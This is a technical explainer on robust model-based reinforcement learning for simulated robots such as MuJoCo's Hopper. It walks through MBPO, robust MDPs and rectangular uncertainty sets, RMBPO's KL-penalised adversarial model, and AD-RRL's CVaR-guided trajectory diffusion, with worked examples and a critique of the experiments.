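# Testing model-based reinforcement-learning agents under changed physics: robust and non-robust baselines, and what robustness costs in the training environment

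## Background: training in a model and meeting different physics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a neural network, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In robot-control research, much of this learning happens in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without damage. The simulator's friction, masses and gravity rarely match those the agent will meet in use, and an agent trained under one set of values can fail under another. Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce agents that still perform well after such a change, without further training.

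### One robot and the vocabulary

Many experiments on this subject run in MuJoCo (short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, Roboti LLC first developed the engine, and Google DeepMind acquired it in 2021 and opened its source code in 2022. Users describe a robot in a text file that includes its masses and friction coefficients, and they can change the physics by editing those values.

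Hopper is one of the standard MuJoCo tasks. The robot is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot connected by three hinges. The software library Gymnasium packages the task for reinforcement learning, and its documentation page *Hopper* gives the details. The agent observes a *state* of eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three hinges, and six velocities. An *action* is a set of three torques, one per hinge, which act for 0.008 seconds. After each action the agent receives a *reward*: one point for not having fallen, plus the robot's forward speed in meters per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. The episode ends if the robot falls, meaning that its torso drops below 0.7 meters or tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise the episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. A Hopper that stands still for the full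 episode collects about 1,000 points. Gymnasium lists 3,800 as the reward threshold for the task, which requires an average speed of about 2.8 meters per second.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The *transition probabilities*, written P, give the chance of each possible next state after a given action in a given state. For Hopper, P stands for MuJoCo with one particular set of masses and friction coefficients, and a different friction coefficient makes a different P. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the current state and action suffice to predict what comes next, with no need for the earlier history. The agent's goal is a high *discounted return*, the expected sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less:

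J(π, P) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly matter. The *value* V(s) of a state s is the agent's expected discounted return from s onward.

The P in which the agent trains is the *nominal environment*, written P₀. *Dynamics misspecification* is a difference between P₀ and the physics under which the agent is tested or deployed.

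### Learning inside a learned model

Model-free algorithms improve the policy directly from experience in the environment, and they need a great deal of it. Model-based algorithms first use the experience to fit a *transition model*, a learned function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. They then let the policy practice on the model's predictions. The reference example is model-based policy optimization, or MBPO, which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built as a repeating loop:

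1. The current policy acts in the real environment (for Hopper, the nominal MuJoCo simulation), and the algorithm stores every transition.
2. Every 1,000 steps, the algorithm refits the transition model to all stored data. The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks, each of which outputs a probability distribution over the next state and reward.
3. The algorithm draws states at random from the stored data and, from each, lets the policy run inside the model for k steps. At every step one network, picked at random, supplies the prediction. MBPO generates 400 of these imagined rollouts for each real step.
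4. A standard model-free method, soft actor-critic, updates the policy on the imagined data. MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates per real step, more than model-free training usually tolerates.

MBPO learns from fewer real steps than soft actor-critic alone. On Ant, a four-legged MuJoCo robot, it needed 300,000 real steps to reach the return that soft actor-critic reached in 3 million. On Hopper it needed about 105,000 steps, or 14 minutes of simulated time.

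Imagined rollouts help only when they are short. In the best Hopper configuration, the rollout length k grew from 1 to 15 steps during training, though single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate but produced a worse policy, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively.

### Model error, compounding and changed physics

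A policy that earns a high return in imagined rollouts can still do badly in deployment, for reasons that call for different remedies.

*Model error* is the difference between the learned transition model and the nominal environment. Janner and colleagues measure it one step at a time, as the average distance between the predicted and the true distribution of next states. More data from the nominal environment reduces this error.

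*Compounding* is what happens to that error over a rollout. A slightly wrong prediction becomes the input to the next prediction, and the imagined trajectory drifts away from anything the robot would do. Janner and colleagues give a bound that separates the two effects. Write P̂ for the learned model, ε for its one-step error, δ for how far the policy has changed since it collected the data, and R for the largest possible reward. Then

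J(π, P₀) ≥ J(π, P̂) − 2γR(ε + 2δ)/(1 − γ)² − 4Rδ/(1 − γ)

The denominator is squared because model errors compound over a rollout. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the policy has not changed, so that δ = 0. A one-step model error of 0.5 percent then makes the correction as large as the highest possible return, R/(1 − γ), so the bound guarantees nothing. Short rollouts from real states remove most of this correction. In the corresponding bound for k-step rollouts, the model-error term is 2kε of the highest possible return, provided ε measures the model's error on the states that the current policy visits. In the same example, that is 1 percent for k = 1 and 15 percent for k = 15.

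Dynamics misspecification is a different matter. If P′ stands for the physics at test time, the policy's total disappointment splits into two parts:

J(π, P̂) − J(π, P′) = ( J(π, P̂) − J(π, P₀) ) + ( J(π, P₀) − J(π, P′) )

The first bracket contains model error and its compounding, while the second contains no learned model. A perfect transition model, with P̂ = P₀, would make the first bracket zero but would not shrink the second. More data would not shrink it either, because all the data comes from P₀. MBPO's ensemble has the same limitation. Its seven networks disagree where data is scarce, which helps against model error, but they are all trained on the same floor with the same friction, so with enough data their predictions will converge on the dynamics of that floor only.

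Hopper shows that controlling the first bracket does not control the second. Janner and colleagues found that a trained policy's return inside the learned model was highly correlated with its return in the real simulation, so for this task the first bracket is under reasonable control. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained MBPO on the nominal Hopper, and its return fell when they changed the torso mass or the friction. Model-free agents have the same weakness, although they have no learned model that could be wrong. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, trained the model-free algorithm TD3 directly in the nominal simulator and tested it over a grid of friction, torso-mass and thigh-mass values. They scored each method on a scale that puts TD3 at 0 and M2TD3, a variant that trains against the worst parameters,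 at 1. Averaged over the Hopper grid, an agent trained on random draws from the same ranges scored 2.08. The spread between training runs was wide (0.83 for TD3), but TD3's shortfall was clearly larger.

Ending the episode when the agent falls probably makes return drop further under changed physics. A Hopper that slips and falls at step 100 gets no reward for the remaining 900 steps, so a modest change in friction can eliminate most of its return.

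### Training against the worst dynamics

The usual formal answer to dynamics misspecification is the *robust Markov decision process*, or robust MDP. It replaces the single P₀ with an *uncertainty set* U, a collection of possible dynamics, and judges a policy by its return under the worst member:

max over π of ( min over P ∈ U of J(π, P) )

In the inner minimization, an *adversary*, which is part of the training algorithm, picks dynamics to lower the agent's return. The outer maximization is ordinary policy improvement against those dynamics. The idea dates from the 1970s and has been an active field since the mid-2000s, according to Grand-Clément's (2026) lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

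Ordinary reinforcement learning rests on the Bellman backup, a rule that updates the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. The *robust Bellman backup* inserts the adversary into that rule:

V(s) ← max over a of ( min over p ∈ U(s, a) of E( r + γV(s′) ) )

U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions the adversary can choose from after action a in state s, and s′ is a next state drawn from the chosen p. Removing the "min" gives the ordinary backup.

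In an invented example with γ = 0.99, an upright Hopper has a value of 300 and a fallen one a value of 0. A long hop earns 4 points and keeps the robot upright with probability 0.99 under nominal physics, but only 0.90 under the worst dynamics in the set. A short hop earns 2 points, and its probabilities are 0.98 and 0.96. The ordinary backup gives the long hop 298.0 and the short hop 293.1, so the agent takes the long one. The robust backup gives them 271.3 and 287.1, so the agent takes the short one. If the physics is in fact nominal, the robust agent loses about five points of value at that step. Such losses produce the *nominal cost* of robustness, the return that a robust agent gives up in the environment it trained in.

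### Why the adversary is usually too strong

The backup above assumes that the adversary can pick the worst distribution separately for each state-action pair, with no requirement that the picks be consistent with each other. Theorists call this property (s, a)-*rectangularity* because the uncertainty set is then a product of independent sets, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

The assumption makes the problem tractable. When the pieces are independent, the adversary can minimize at each state and action separately, and repeating the backup converges to the true worst-case value. The agent also needs neither memory nor randomness, because some fixed rule that assigns one action to each state is always optimal. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) attributes this result to work from 2005. Without any such structure,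 even the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard to compute, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément proves this by a reduction from the problem of finding a closed tour through every node of a graph. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), approximating the worst-case return is also NP-hard.

Friction is a single number for the whole floor, so if it is low when the Hopper lands, it is also low when the Hopper pushes off. But a rectangular adversary can make the floor slippery for the landing and sticky for the next push, or slippery for one torque and sticky for another in the same position.

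A small example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how much this can matter. An agent at a junction has two actions. One leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1, the other to a bad state that gives nothing, and the agent returns to the junction from either state. A hidden switch, which never changes, determines which action is the good one. With γ = 0.9, an agent that chooses by coin toss at every visit has a worst-case return of 2.37. An agent that tosses the coin only on the first visit, then keeps that action if it led to the good state and otherwise changes to the other, gets 4.29. If the problem is made rectangular, the adversary can choose the outcome of each action separately, so it sends both to the bad state. Every policy then has a worst-case return of exactly 0, even though no position of the switch makes both actions bad.

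Friction and mass behave like the switch. Zouitine and colleagues describe the uncertainty sets in their benchmark as non-rectangular and say the same of most real-life situations. An algorithm can still run the robust backup on such a set. Grand-Clément shows that the backup converges there too, but its limit may not be the worst-case value the designer asked for. The limit is the value against the stronger adversary who mixes and matches. That adversary has all the original options and more, so the limit can be too low but never too high. It is still a valid guarantee for every P in the set, but it also guards against physics that cannot occur.

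One weaker assumption is *s-rectangularity*, under which the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. This rules out the mix-up between actions in the junction example, but the adversary can still change the floor between landing and push-off. Robust methods for learned models mostly keep the stronger assumption, which Herremans and colleagues adopt explicitly to keep the problem tractable.

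The usual test is a *perturbation sweep*, which runs a finished policy at a range of friction or mass values and holds each value constant for a whole episode. A rectangular adversary can change the physics during an episode, so the agent that does best against it in training need not do best in the sweep.

Average-case training does not use an adversary. Domain randomization, for example, trains a policy on randomly drawn physical parameters and maximizes its mean return over them. A policy that hops fast on most floors and falls on a few can still have a high mean return, but worst-case training scores it only on the floors where it falls.

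To measure the effect of a robust method, an experimenter compares the agent with its non-robust counterpart, the same algorithm without the robustness component. For a robust version of MBPO, the counterpart is MBPO itself. The comparison shows whether the robust agent's return falls less as friction, mass or gravity move away from their training values, and how much return it loses when they don't change. It also shows whether the robust agent needs more steps in the real environment to learn the task, which would offset some of the reduction in real steps that makes a learned model attractive.

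## Training against a pessimistic version of the learned model

Some robust methods let the adversary change the training simulator itself, for instance by lowering the friction while the agent learns. This requires a simulator whose physical parameters the algorithm can set, which a real robot doesn't have. In a model-based agent, the adversary can instead change the transition model's predictions, because the policy learns from them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, preprint 2024, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) takes this approach. Its algorithm, robust model-based policy optimization (RMBPO), keeps MBPO's training loop and adds a second neural network that shifts the transition model's predictions toward outcomes that are bad for the agent. The policy trains on the shifted predictions, while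 all real experience still comes from the nominal environment.

### The adversary's loss

An adversary without limits would predict that every hop ends in a fall, and the policy could learn nothing from it. RMBPO therefore charges the second network for moving away from the transition model, and it measures the distance by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. Write p for the transition model's distribution over next states and g for the second network's. Then

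KL(g ‖ p) = E( ln g(x) − ln p(x) ), with x drawn from g

The divergence is zero when g and p are identical, and it grows as g puts more probability on outcomes that are unlikely under p. In the invented long-hop example, the hop ended in a fall with probability 0.01 under nominal physics and 0.10 under the worst dynamics, so KL(g ‖ p) is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99), or about 0.14. Swapping g and p changes the result to 0.07.

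A KL uncertainty set contains, for each state and action, every g whose divergence from p stays below a chosen radius. RMBPO replaces the radius with a price. It trains the second network to minimize

L = KL(g ‖ p) + η · E( ln g(s′, r) · (r + γV(s′)) )

The next state s′ and reward r are samples from g, V is the current policy's value, and η ("eta") sets the strength of the adversary. The first term keeps g close to p. The second contains a log-probability where a reader might expect a plain average, which is a standard device for training a network on its own samples. Each gradient step treats the samples as fixed and pushes down the log-probability of each one in proportion to its value, r + γV(s′), so good outcomes lose probability to bad ones. On average, the step goes in the same direction as a step that minimizes

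KL(g ‖ p) + η · E( r + γV(s′) )

In this form, η sets the trade-off between the agent's expected value and distance from the transition model p. At η = 0, the second network's optimum is to copy p, and RMBPO reduces to MBPO, its non-robust counterpart. Estimating the gradient from samples makes it noisy, so RMBPO subtracts V(s) from each r + γV(s′), which greatly reduces its variance without changing its average.

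The value-lowering term comes from RAMBO, an algorithm that Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes published in 2022 for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed data set. RAMBO trains its model both to predict the transitions in the data set and to lower the policy's value. The model stays mostly accurate where data is plentiful but becomes pessimistic where data is missing, so the policy learns to stay near the data. This pessimism protects against model error, whereas RMBPO uses the same term to protect against dynamics misspecification. RMBPO's agent keeps collecting data, so its transition model becomes accurate wherever the policy goes, and the second network continues to shift the model's predictions there.

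### The training loop

RMBPO collects real transitions and refits the transition model p just as MBPO does. It then updates the second network g with the loss above. g has the same architecture as p and takes the state, the action and p's prediction as inputs. The policy trains on rollouts from g instead of p, and the new value estimates are used in the loss in the next round.

In the preprint, the second network's learning rate is a tenth of the transition model's, which was found to make returns vary much less during training. One weakness is that the cautious policy also gathers the data, so if it avoids long, fast hops, the transition model has few examples of them to learn from. As future work, the preprint proposes adding a second, non-robust policy so that caution does not limit exploration.

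### A case small enough to solve by hand

Suppose the next state is a single number x, the transition model predicts a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1), and the agent's value is v(x) = x, so that higher is better. Let the adversary move the mean to m and keep the variance at 1. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is m²/2 and the expected value is m, so the adversary minimizes

m²/2 + ηm

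The minimum is at m = −η, so the adversary lowers the expected next state by η, which gives a KL divergence of η²/2. With η = 0.3, the mean moves to −0.3 and the divergence is 0.045. Fixing the variance does not change the result, because the same distribution is optimal for an adversary that can choose any distribution.

Herremans and colleagues used their loss to fit a Gaussian for this value function, for v(x) = −x and for v(x) = x². As expected, the pessimism grew with η. For v(x) = x², which has its minimum at x = 0, the best adversary leaves the mean at 0 and shrinks the variance to 1/(1 + 2η), so more of the probability is near the worst outcome.

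More generally, if the transition model predicts a standard deviation σ, and value rises by c for each unit of x, the adversary shifts the mean by ησ²c. It therefore moves predictions furthest where value changes steeply and the transition model predicts a lot of noise. The resulting KL divergence, η²σ²c²/2, also differs from state to state. Setting η fixes the adversary's penalty per unit of KL divergence, and the radius of the uncertainty set then depends on both that penalty and the state.

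For the same reason, a value of η means little outside the task it was tuned for. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies V by ten, so η must be divided by ten to give the same adversary. The preprint used 0.3 for balancing a pole on a cart, 0.004 for Hopper and 0.001 for the two-legged Walker2d. It suggests that these differences may be linked to the size of the state space, which fits the Gaussian case, where the loss of value adds up over the dimensions of the state. A value such as η = 0.004 also can't be converted into a physical change such as 10 percent more mass.

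### Which changes in physics the set contains

KL divergence is infinite if g gives any probability to an outcome outside the *support* of p, the set of outcomes that p allows. Herremans and colleagues chose KL partly because this keeps the adversary from using transitions that are impossible in the nominal environment.

In a deterministic simulator, an adversary limited by a KL constraint cannot change the dynamics. Given a state and an action, MuJoCo always computes the same next state, so the support is a single point. Any other prediction has infinite divergence, so a KL set of any finite radius contains only the nominal dynamics, and the robust problem is the same as the ordinary one. Gaussian models approach this result as σ shrinks. Moving the mean by a distance d gives a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²), which grows without bound, and the adversary's preferred shift, ησ²c, goes to zero.

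This problem is easy to miss with a learned model, because a network that outputs a Gaussian always predicts some spread. In a deterministic environment, that spread comes only from the network's imperfect fit to its data. As the fit improves, σ falls and the adversary weakens at the same η, so better data would make the agent less robust.

The RMBPO experiments remove this difficulty by making the environment random. They add Gaussian noise, which the agent cannot see, to each action before the simulator executes it. For Hopper and Walker2d the noise has a variance of 0.005, or a standard deviation of about 0.07 on commands that run from −1 to 1. For the pole-balancing task the variance is 0.2. The nominal environment is therefore a noisy version of the standard task, and RMBPO's returns are comparable only with those of an MBPO agent trained under the same noise.

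With noise on the actions, the pessimistic model can represent some changes in physics but not others. It can represent a weaker motor, because a command that produces too little torque looks like an unlucky draw of the noise. If a motor delivers 10 percent less torque than it should, a full command of 1 has the effect of 0.9, and the divergence for that hinge is about 0.1²/(2 × 0.005) = 1. This is much larger than the 0.045 in the one-dimensional example, but still finite.

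Changing gravity, by contrast, makes the divergence infinite. While a Hopper is in the air, its center of mass accelerates downward at 9.81 meters per second squared whatever its hinges do, so a Hopper under stronger gravity reaches states that the nominal one cannot reach with any draw of the torque noise. A change in mass generally has the same effect. A heavier torso recoils less when the leg swings, and except by coincidence, the resulting velocities do not match any that the original robot could have reached with different torques. A KL set around the true noisy Hopper therefore excludes the changes in mass and gravity that a perturbation sweep typically applies.

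RMBPO, however, builds its set around the learned p, a Gaussian that gives every next state some probability. The set can therefore contain such a change, but the size of the divergence depends on the network. Over one 0.008-second step, a 10 percent rise in gravity adds 0.0078 meters per second of downward speed. The divergence is only 0.012 if the network predicts vertical speed with a standard deviation of 0.05, but 1.2 if the standard deviation is 0.005. Whether the agent trains against stronger gravity thus depends on how confident the network is, which has nothing to do with gravity. In their 2026 paper on making a trained agent robust, Herremans and colleagues switched to a distance between states that does not require overlapping support.

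Even when the set contains a change in mass, the adversary need not produce anything like it, because the set is rectangular. For these reasons, we cannot tell from theory alone whether RMBPO protects against a heavier torso or a slippery floor, and we need a sweep to find out.

### What the performance bound guarantees

Herremans and colleagues extend the bound of Janner and colleagues on the nominal return to a policy that trains in g. With ε, δ and R as in the original, it reads

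J(π, P₀) ≥ J(π, g) − 2γR(ε + 2δ + ε_g)/(1 − γ)² − 4Rδ/(1 − γ)

The new quantity, ε_g, measures the gap between g and p in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The gap is averaged over the states that the policy visits at each time step, and ε_g is the largest of these averages. Keeping the KL divergence small also keeps ε_g small, because the total variation distance is never more than √(KL/2). This was the other reason for choosing KL.

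Take γ = 0.99 and R = 1, and suppose that the transition model is perfect and the policy has not changed, so that ε and δ are zero. A gap of ε_g = 0.01 then costs

2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 198

The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a gap of 0.01, a policy with a perfect score in the pessimistic model would have a guaranteed nominal return of −98, which every policy exceeds if rewards cannot be negative. A gap of 0.01 is small, corresponding to a shift of a fortieth of a standard deviation in the Gaussian example. The adversary with η = 0.3 produces a gap of 0.12 and a correction of about 2,400.

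Short rollouts shrink this correction, as they shrink the one for model error. With ε_g = 0.01, the correction is 2 points out of 100 for single-step rollouts and 30 points for 15-step ones. Janner and colleagues had the same difficulty with worst-case model error. They found such bounds too pessimistic to justify using a model at all, so they turned to error rates measured in experiments.

The extra term matters only when the adversary has failed and its predictions are accidentally optimistic, which its training should already prevent. If g does lower the policy's return, as it is trained to do, then J(π, g) is no higher than the return in the ordinary learned model, and Janner and colleagues' original bound holds with J(π, g) on the right-hand side and no ε_g. Neither version of the bound includes the changed physics P′, so neither guarantees robustness. They limit, very loosely, how badly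 the agent can do in the environment where it trained.

### Experiments against MBPO and other robust methods

The preprint compared RMBPO with MBPO on three MuJoCo tasks, with the settings below.

| Task | Real environment steps | η | Variance of the action noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | 15,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hopper | 125,000 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 230,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

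The training budgets for Hopper and InvertedPendulum match MBPO's. The Walker2d runs stopped at 230,000 steps instead of MBPO's usual 300,000 to save computing time. The Walker2d agents had therefore not finished the usual training when they were compared, and the comparison could change by 300,000 steps if the robust agent learns at a different speed.

After training, the researchers tested each fixed policy in two kinds of sweep. One changed a physical parameter of the simulator, and the other raised the standard deviation of the action noise. To avoid choosing conditions that favored RMBPO, they varied the same parameters as an influential 2017 paper on adversarial training, which were torso mass and friction for the walking robots. They also used the same three random seeds in every experiment, so they could not pick the best runs for each task. They report a notable improvement in robustness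 under changed physics.

The shaded bands in the preprint's plots are 95 percent bootstrap intervals over only three training runs, so they cannot extend beyond the best and worst run. There is a one-in-four chance that three independent runs all fall on the same side of the true median, so the real coverage is at most about 75 percent. A clear separation between the two curves over a wide range of masses is still good evidence of a difference, but a narrow gap at a single friction value is not.

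The final version tests policies while two physical parameters change at once, which is harder than changing either alone. It also adds Walker Walk, a task from a different benchmark suite, the DeepMind Control Suite, and compares RMBPO with other robust methods. It reports that RMBPO matches or outperforms them on a variety of locomotion tasks, always with fewer samples and often with fewer assumptions about the simulator. On the tasks where RMBPO only matches them, its advantage is that it needs less real experience, which may not matter to someone with a fast, adjustable simulator.

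Herremans and colleagues also plotted the full distribution of episode returns from the sweeps. RMBPO had fewer low-return episodes than MBPO, which is what training against bad dynamics should achieve. A mean over episodes could have hidden this difference. They report that the improvement sometimes came with lower performance in the nominal environment, which they describe as an expected trade-off.

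This admission is easy to miss in the abstract of *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting*, which promises better performance in changed environments "while maintaining the data-efficiency of the base algorithm". Data-efficiency concerns the number of real steps, so an agent can keep MBPO's step budget and still finish with a lower nominal return. Herremans and colleagues, the same team, were more direct a year later, when they proposed a method that leaves training unchanged. They gave as one of its merits that it avoids the performance decay or instability typical of adversarial training.

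RMBPO produces an ordinary prediction and a pessimistic one for the same state and action, so comparing them shows what the adversary learned. In Hopper, the largest changes were faster torso rotation, slower hinge movement and lower forward speed. These make the robot tip over more easily and cover less ground, the two ways to lose reward in this task. The comparison is a useful check that the second network found something physically sensible and did not just exploit a quirk of the value function. Slower hinges and lower forward speed look somewhat like the effects of a heavier body or weaker motors, so some protection against added mass is plausible. However, a slippery floor would mostly change what happens at the foot, and faster rotation seems an odd result of a heavier torso. Any resemblance to a particular mass or friction is a by-product of the adversary learning to make the Hopper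 fall.

### Adapting the model to the policy in offline learning

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea back to RAMBO's offline setting with an algorithm called ROMBRL, first released in 2025. Offline methods usually fit a model once for accurate prediction and then train a policy in it for high return, so the two objectives don't match and the model never adapts to the policy. RAMBO does adapt its model, but it updates the model and the policy in turn, holding the other fixed each time. Chen and colleagues object that this has no guarantee of convergence and tends to make the policy too cautious. In ROMBRL, each policy update takes into account how the worst-case model will respond to it. The uncertainty set reverses the order of the KL divergence, to KL(p ‖ g), and limits its average over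 the data set. Its radius is large enough to include, with high probability, the environment that generated the data, so it addresses model error. On nine MuJoCo tasks, scored so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100, ROMBRL averaged 92.8 in the standard environment and 93.4 with random noise of 5 percent on every state change. RAMBO fell from 82.7 to 66.0, and MOBILE, the strongest method without an adversary, from 95.9 to 85.3. MOBILE is a different algorithm, so its 3.1-point lead in the standard environment does not measure how much return ROMBRL loses there by being robust. The noise also averages out to zero over time, whereas a heavier torso has an effect in the same direction at every step.

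## Training on the worst trajectories a diffusion model generates

RMBPO's adversary changes a learned model's predictions one step at a time, whereas Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning (AD-RRL; Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) works on whole short trajectories. AD-RRL learns a diffusion model of the nominal environment, steers that model toward trajectories with low return, and trains the policy on them.

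### Generating a whole trajectory at once

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data. Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to a real example, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the example almost completely, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of N denoising steps.

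A trajectory diffusion model generates short sequences of states, actions and rewards, each written τ. At denoising step i, it draws a slightly cleaner trajectory from a Gaussian with mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i. The network computes μ_i from the current noisy trajectory, and a fixed schedule sets Σ_i.

MBPO's errors compound because each predicted state is the input for the next. A diffusion model refines all the states together, so if the third state doesn't fit the fourth, later denoising steps can still correct either one.

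A step-by-step model can get each action from the policy as soon as it has predicted a state, but a model that generates the whole trajectory at once needs the actions before the states exist. *World Models via Policy-Guided Trajectory Diffusion* (Rigter, Yamada and Posner, 2023) solves this with PolyGRAD, the non-robust method on which AD-RRL builds. PolyGRAD starts with random states and random actions. At each of 128 denoising steps, it estimates the clean states and shifts the actions in the direction that makes them more probable under the current policy in those states. The network then denoises the states given the new actions, so the two sequences come to agree. If the shifts are too large, the actions cluster around the policy's mean, so PolyGRAD adjusts the size of the shifts until the spread of the actions matches the policy's. At every denoising step, it also sets the first state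 of the trajectory to a real state from the stored data.

The simpler method of drawing fresh actions from the policy at every denoising step gave very poor results, because each new set of actions changes the states, and the policy would choose different actions in the changed states. Training with PolyGRAD becomes unstable if the policy changes quickly, and the generated actions stop matching the policy when the policy's standard deviation falls below about 0.1.

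Joint generation does not always reduce compounding error. Rigter and colleagues trained several models on the same million transitions, replayed the generated actions in MuJoCo and measured how far the predicted states were from the simulated ones. On ten-step trajectories, PolyGRAD was more accurate than an ensemble like MBPO's, whose error grew quickly with trajectory length. But on Hopper and HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot), the most accurate model was a diffusion model that predicts one step at a time, and PolyGRAD's own error rose when they trained it on trajectories of 50 or 200 steps. PolyGRAD's clearer advantage over step-by-step diffusion is speed, because it runs the denoising process once per trajectory instead of once per time step.

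*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more favorable evidence from offline learning. Across nine locomotion tasks, algorithms using a multi-step diffusion model performed 44 percent better than those using traditional one-step models. The comparison changes both the model type and the number of steps, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from joint generation.

### Conditional value at risk

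AD-RRL's objective is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. Suppose a policy's return is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, so its mean is 55. With α = 0.2, CVaR averages the worst two of the ten returns, 10 and 20, so it is 15. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean of all returns, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible return.

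CVaR looks like a measure of bad luck under known dynamics, but it can also be written as a worst case over changed probabilities. Write Z(τ) for the return of a trajectory and ξ(τ) for a weight that an adversary assigns to it. Then

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E( ξ(τ) Z(τ) ), with 0 ≤ ξ(τ) ≤ 1/α and E( ξ(τ) ) = 1

The average is over trajectories from the nominal model. The adversary can make any trajectory more likely, by a factor of at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. In the example, 1/α is 5, so the adversary can raise a return's probability from 0.1 to at most 0.5. It lowers the mean the most, to 15, by giving the returns of 10 and 20 a probability of 0.5 each.

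This form connects risk aversion to robustness. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the dynamics' transition probabilities, so changing the dynamics multiplies each trajectory's probability by some weight. If no weight exceeds 1/α, the policy's mean return under the new dynamics is at least its CVaR under the old ones.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that CVaR exactly equals the worst mean an adversary can produce by multiplying individual transition probabilities by factors of its choice, if the product of those factors along any trajectory cannot exceed 1/α. The paper uses costs, so it maximizes where this account minimizes. With α = 0.1, the adversary can make one transition ten times as likely, or two transitions about three times as likely each. Chow and colleagues consider rectangular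 adversaries very conservative by comparison.

### Deriving the guided denoising step

AD-RRL trains on the worst fraction α of trajectories, which it must sample from the diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, their distribution is proportional to the model's ordinary distribution multiplied by the probability that a trajectory is among the worst. That probability is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient to guide denoising. AD-RRL replaces it with exp(−c_i Z(τ)), which falls smoothly as the return Z(τ) rises. The constant c_i sets how strongly denoising step i is guided toward low returns.

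One denoising step draws a trajectory x from a Gaussian with mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i. Let g be the gradient of the predicted return at μ_i, so that near μ_i the return is roughly Z(μ_i) + gᵀ(x − μ_i). Multiplying the Gaussian by the steering factor gives a density whose exponent, apart from a constant, is

−½(x − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − μ_i) − c_i gᵀ(x − μ_i)

Completing the square shows that this is another Gaussian with the same covariance and the mean

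μ_i − c_i Σ_i g

The guided step therefore moves the trajectory against the gradient of predicted return. In the Gaussian case, RMBPO's adversary applies a shift of the same form, a strength multiplied by a variance and a slope.

The limit of 1/α determines c_i. At a point x, the guided density divided by the ordinary one is

ξ_i(x) = exp( −c_i gᵀ(x − μ_i) − ½ c_i² gᵀΣ_i g )

The weight of a complete denoising path is the product of these ratios over all N steps. AD-RRL keeps the product within 1/α by giving each step an equal allowance, η_i = (1/α)^(1/N), which has nothing to do with RMBPO's η. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere then evaluate ξ_i at the shifted mean, where the exponent is ½ c_i² gᵀΣ_i g. Setting this equal to log η_i gives

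c_i = √( 2 log η_i / gᵀΣ_i g )

For α = 0.1 and ten denoising steps, η_i is 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, and its natural logarithm is 0.230. The step size is then 0.68/√(gᵀΣ_i g). With PolyGRAD's 128 steps, the numerator drops to 0.19. The full formula also has a second upper limit on c_i, which keeps the shifted trajectory inside a bounded region.

The quantity √(gᵀΣ_i g) is the standard deviation of the predicted return over the samples that one denoising step could draw. In the ten-step example, each shift therefore lowers the predicted return by 0.68 of these standard deviations. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes g ten times larger and c_i ten times smaller, so the shift stays the same, whereas RMBPO's η would need retuning. The drawback is that AD-RRL makes a full-sized shift even where the return hardly depends on the states, and the small gradient that sets the shift's direction there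 may be inaccurate.

At α = 1 the step size is zero, so the guided step is the same as the ordinary one. PolyGRAD is therefore the non-robust counterpart of AD-RRL, as MBPO is of RMBPO.

### The training loop

AD-RRL repeats four stages:

1. The policy acts in the nominal environment, and the algorithm stores the trajectories.
2. The algorithm updates the diffusion model on the stored data. It also trains a second network, of nearly the same design, to predict the discounted sum of rewards in a trajectory that still contains noise. This network supplies the gradient g.
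3. The diffusion model generates ten-step trajectories from real starting states, using the guided denoising step.
4. An on-policy method, advantage actor-critic, improves the policy on the generated trajectories. "On-policy" means that the method learns only from data that the current policy could have produced, which is why PolyGRAD takes such care over the actions.

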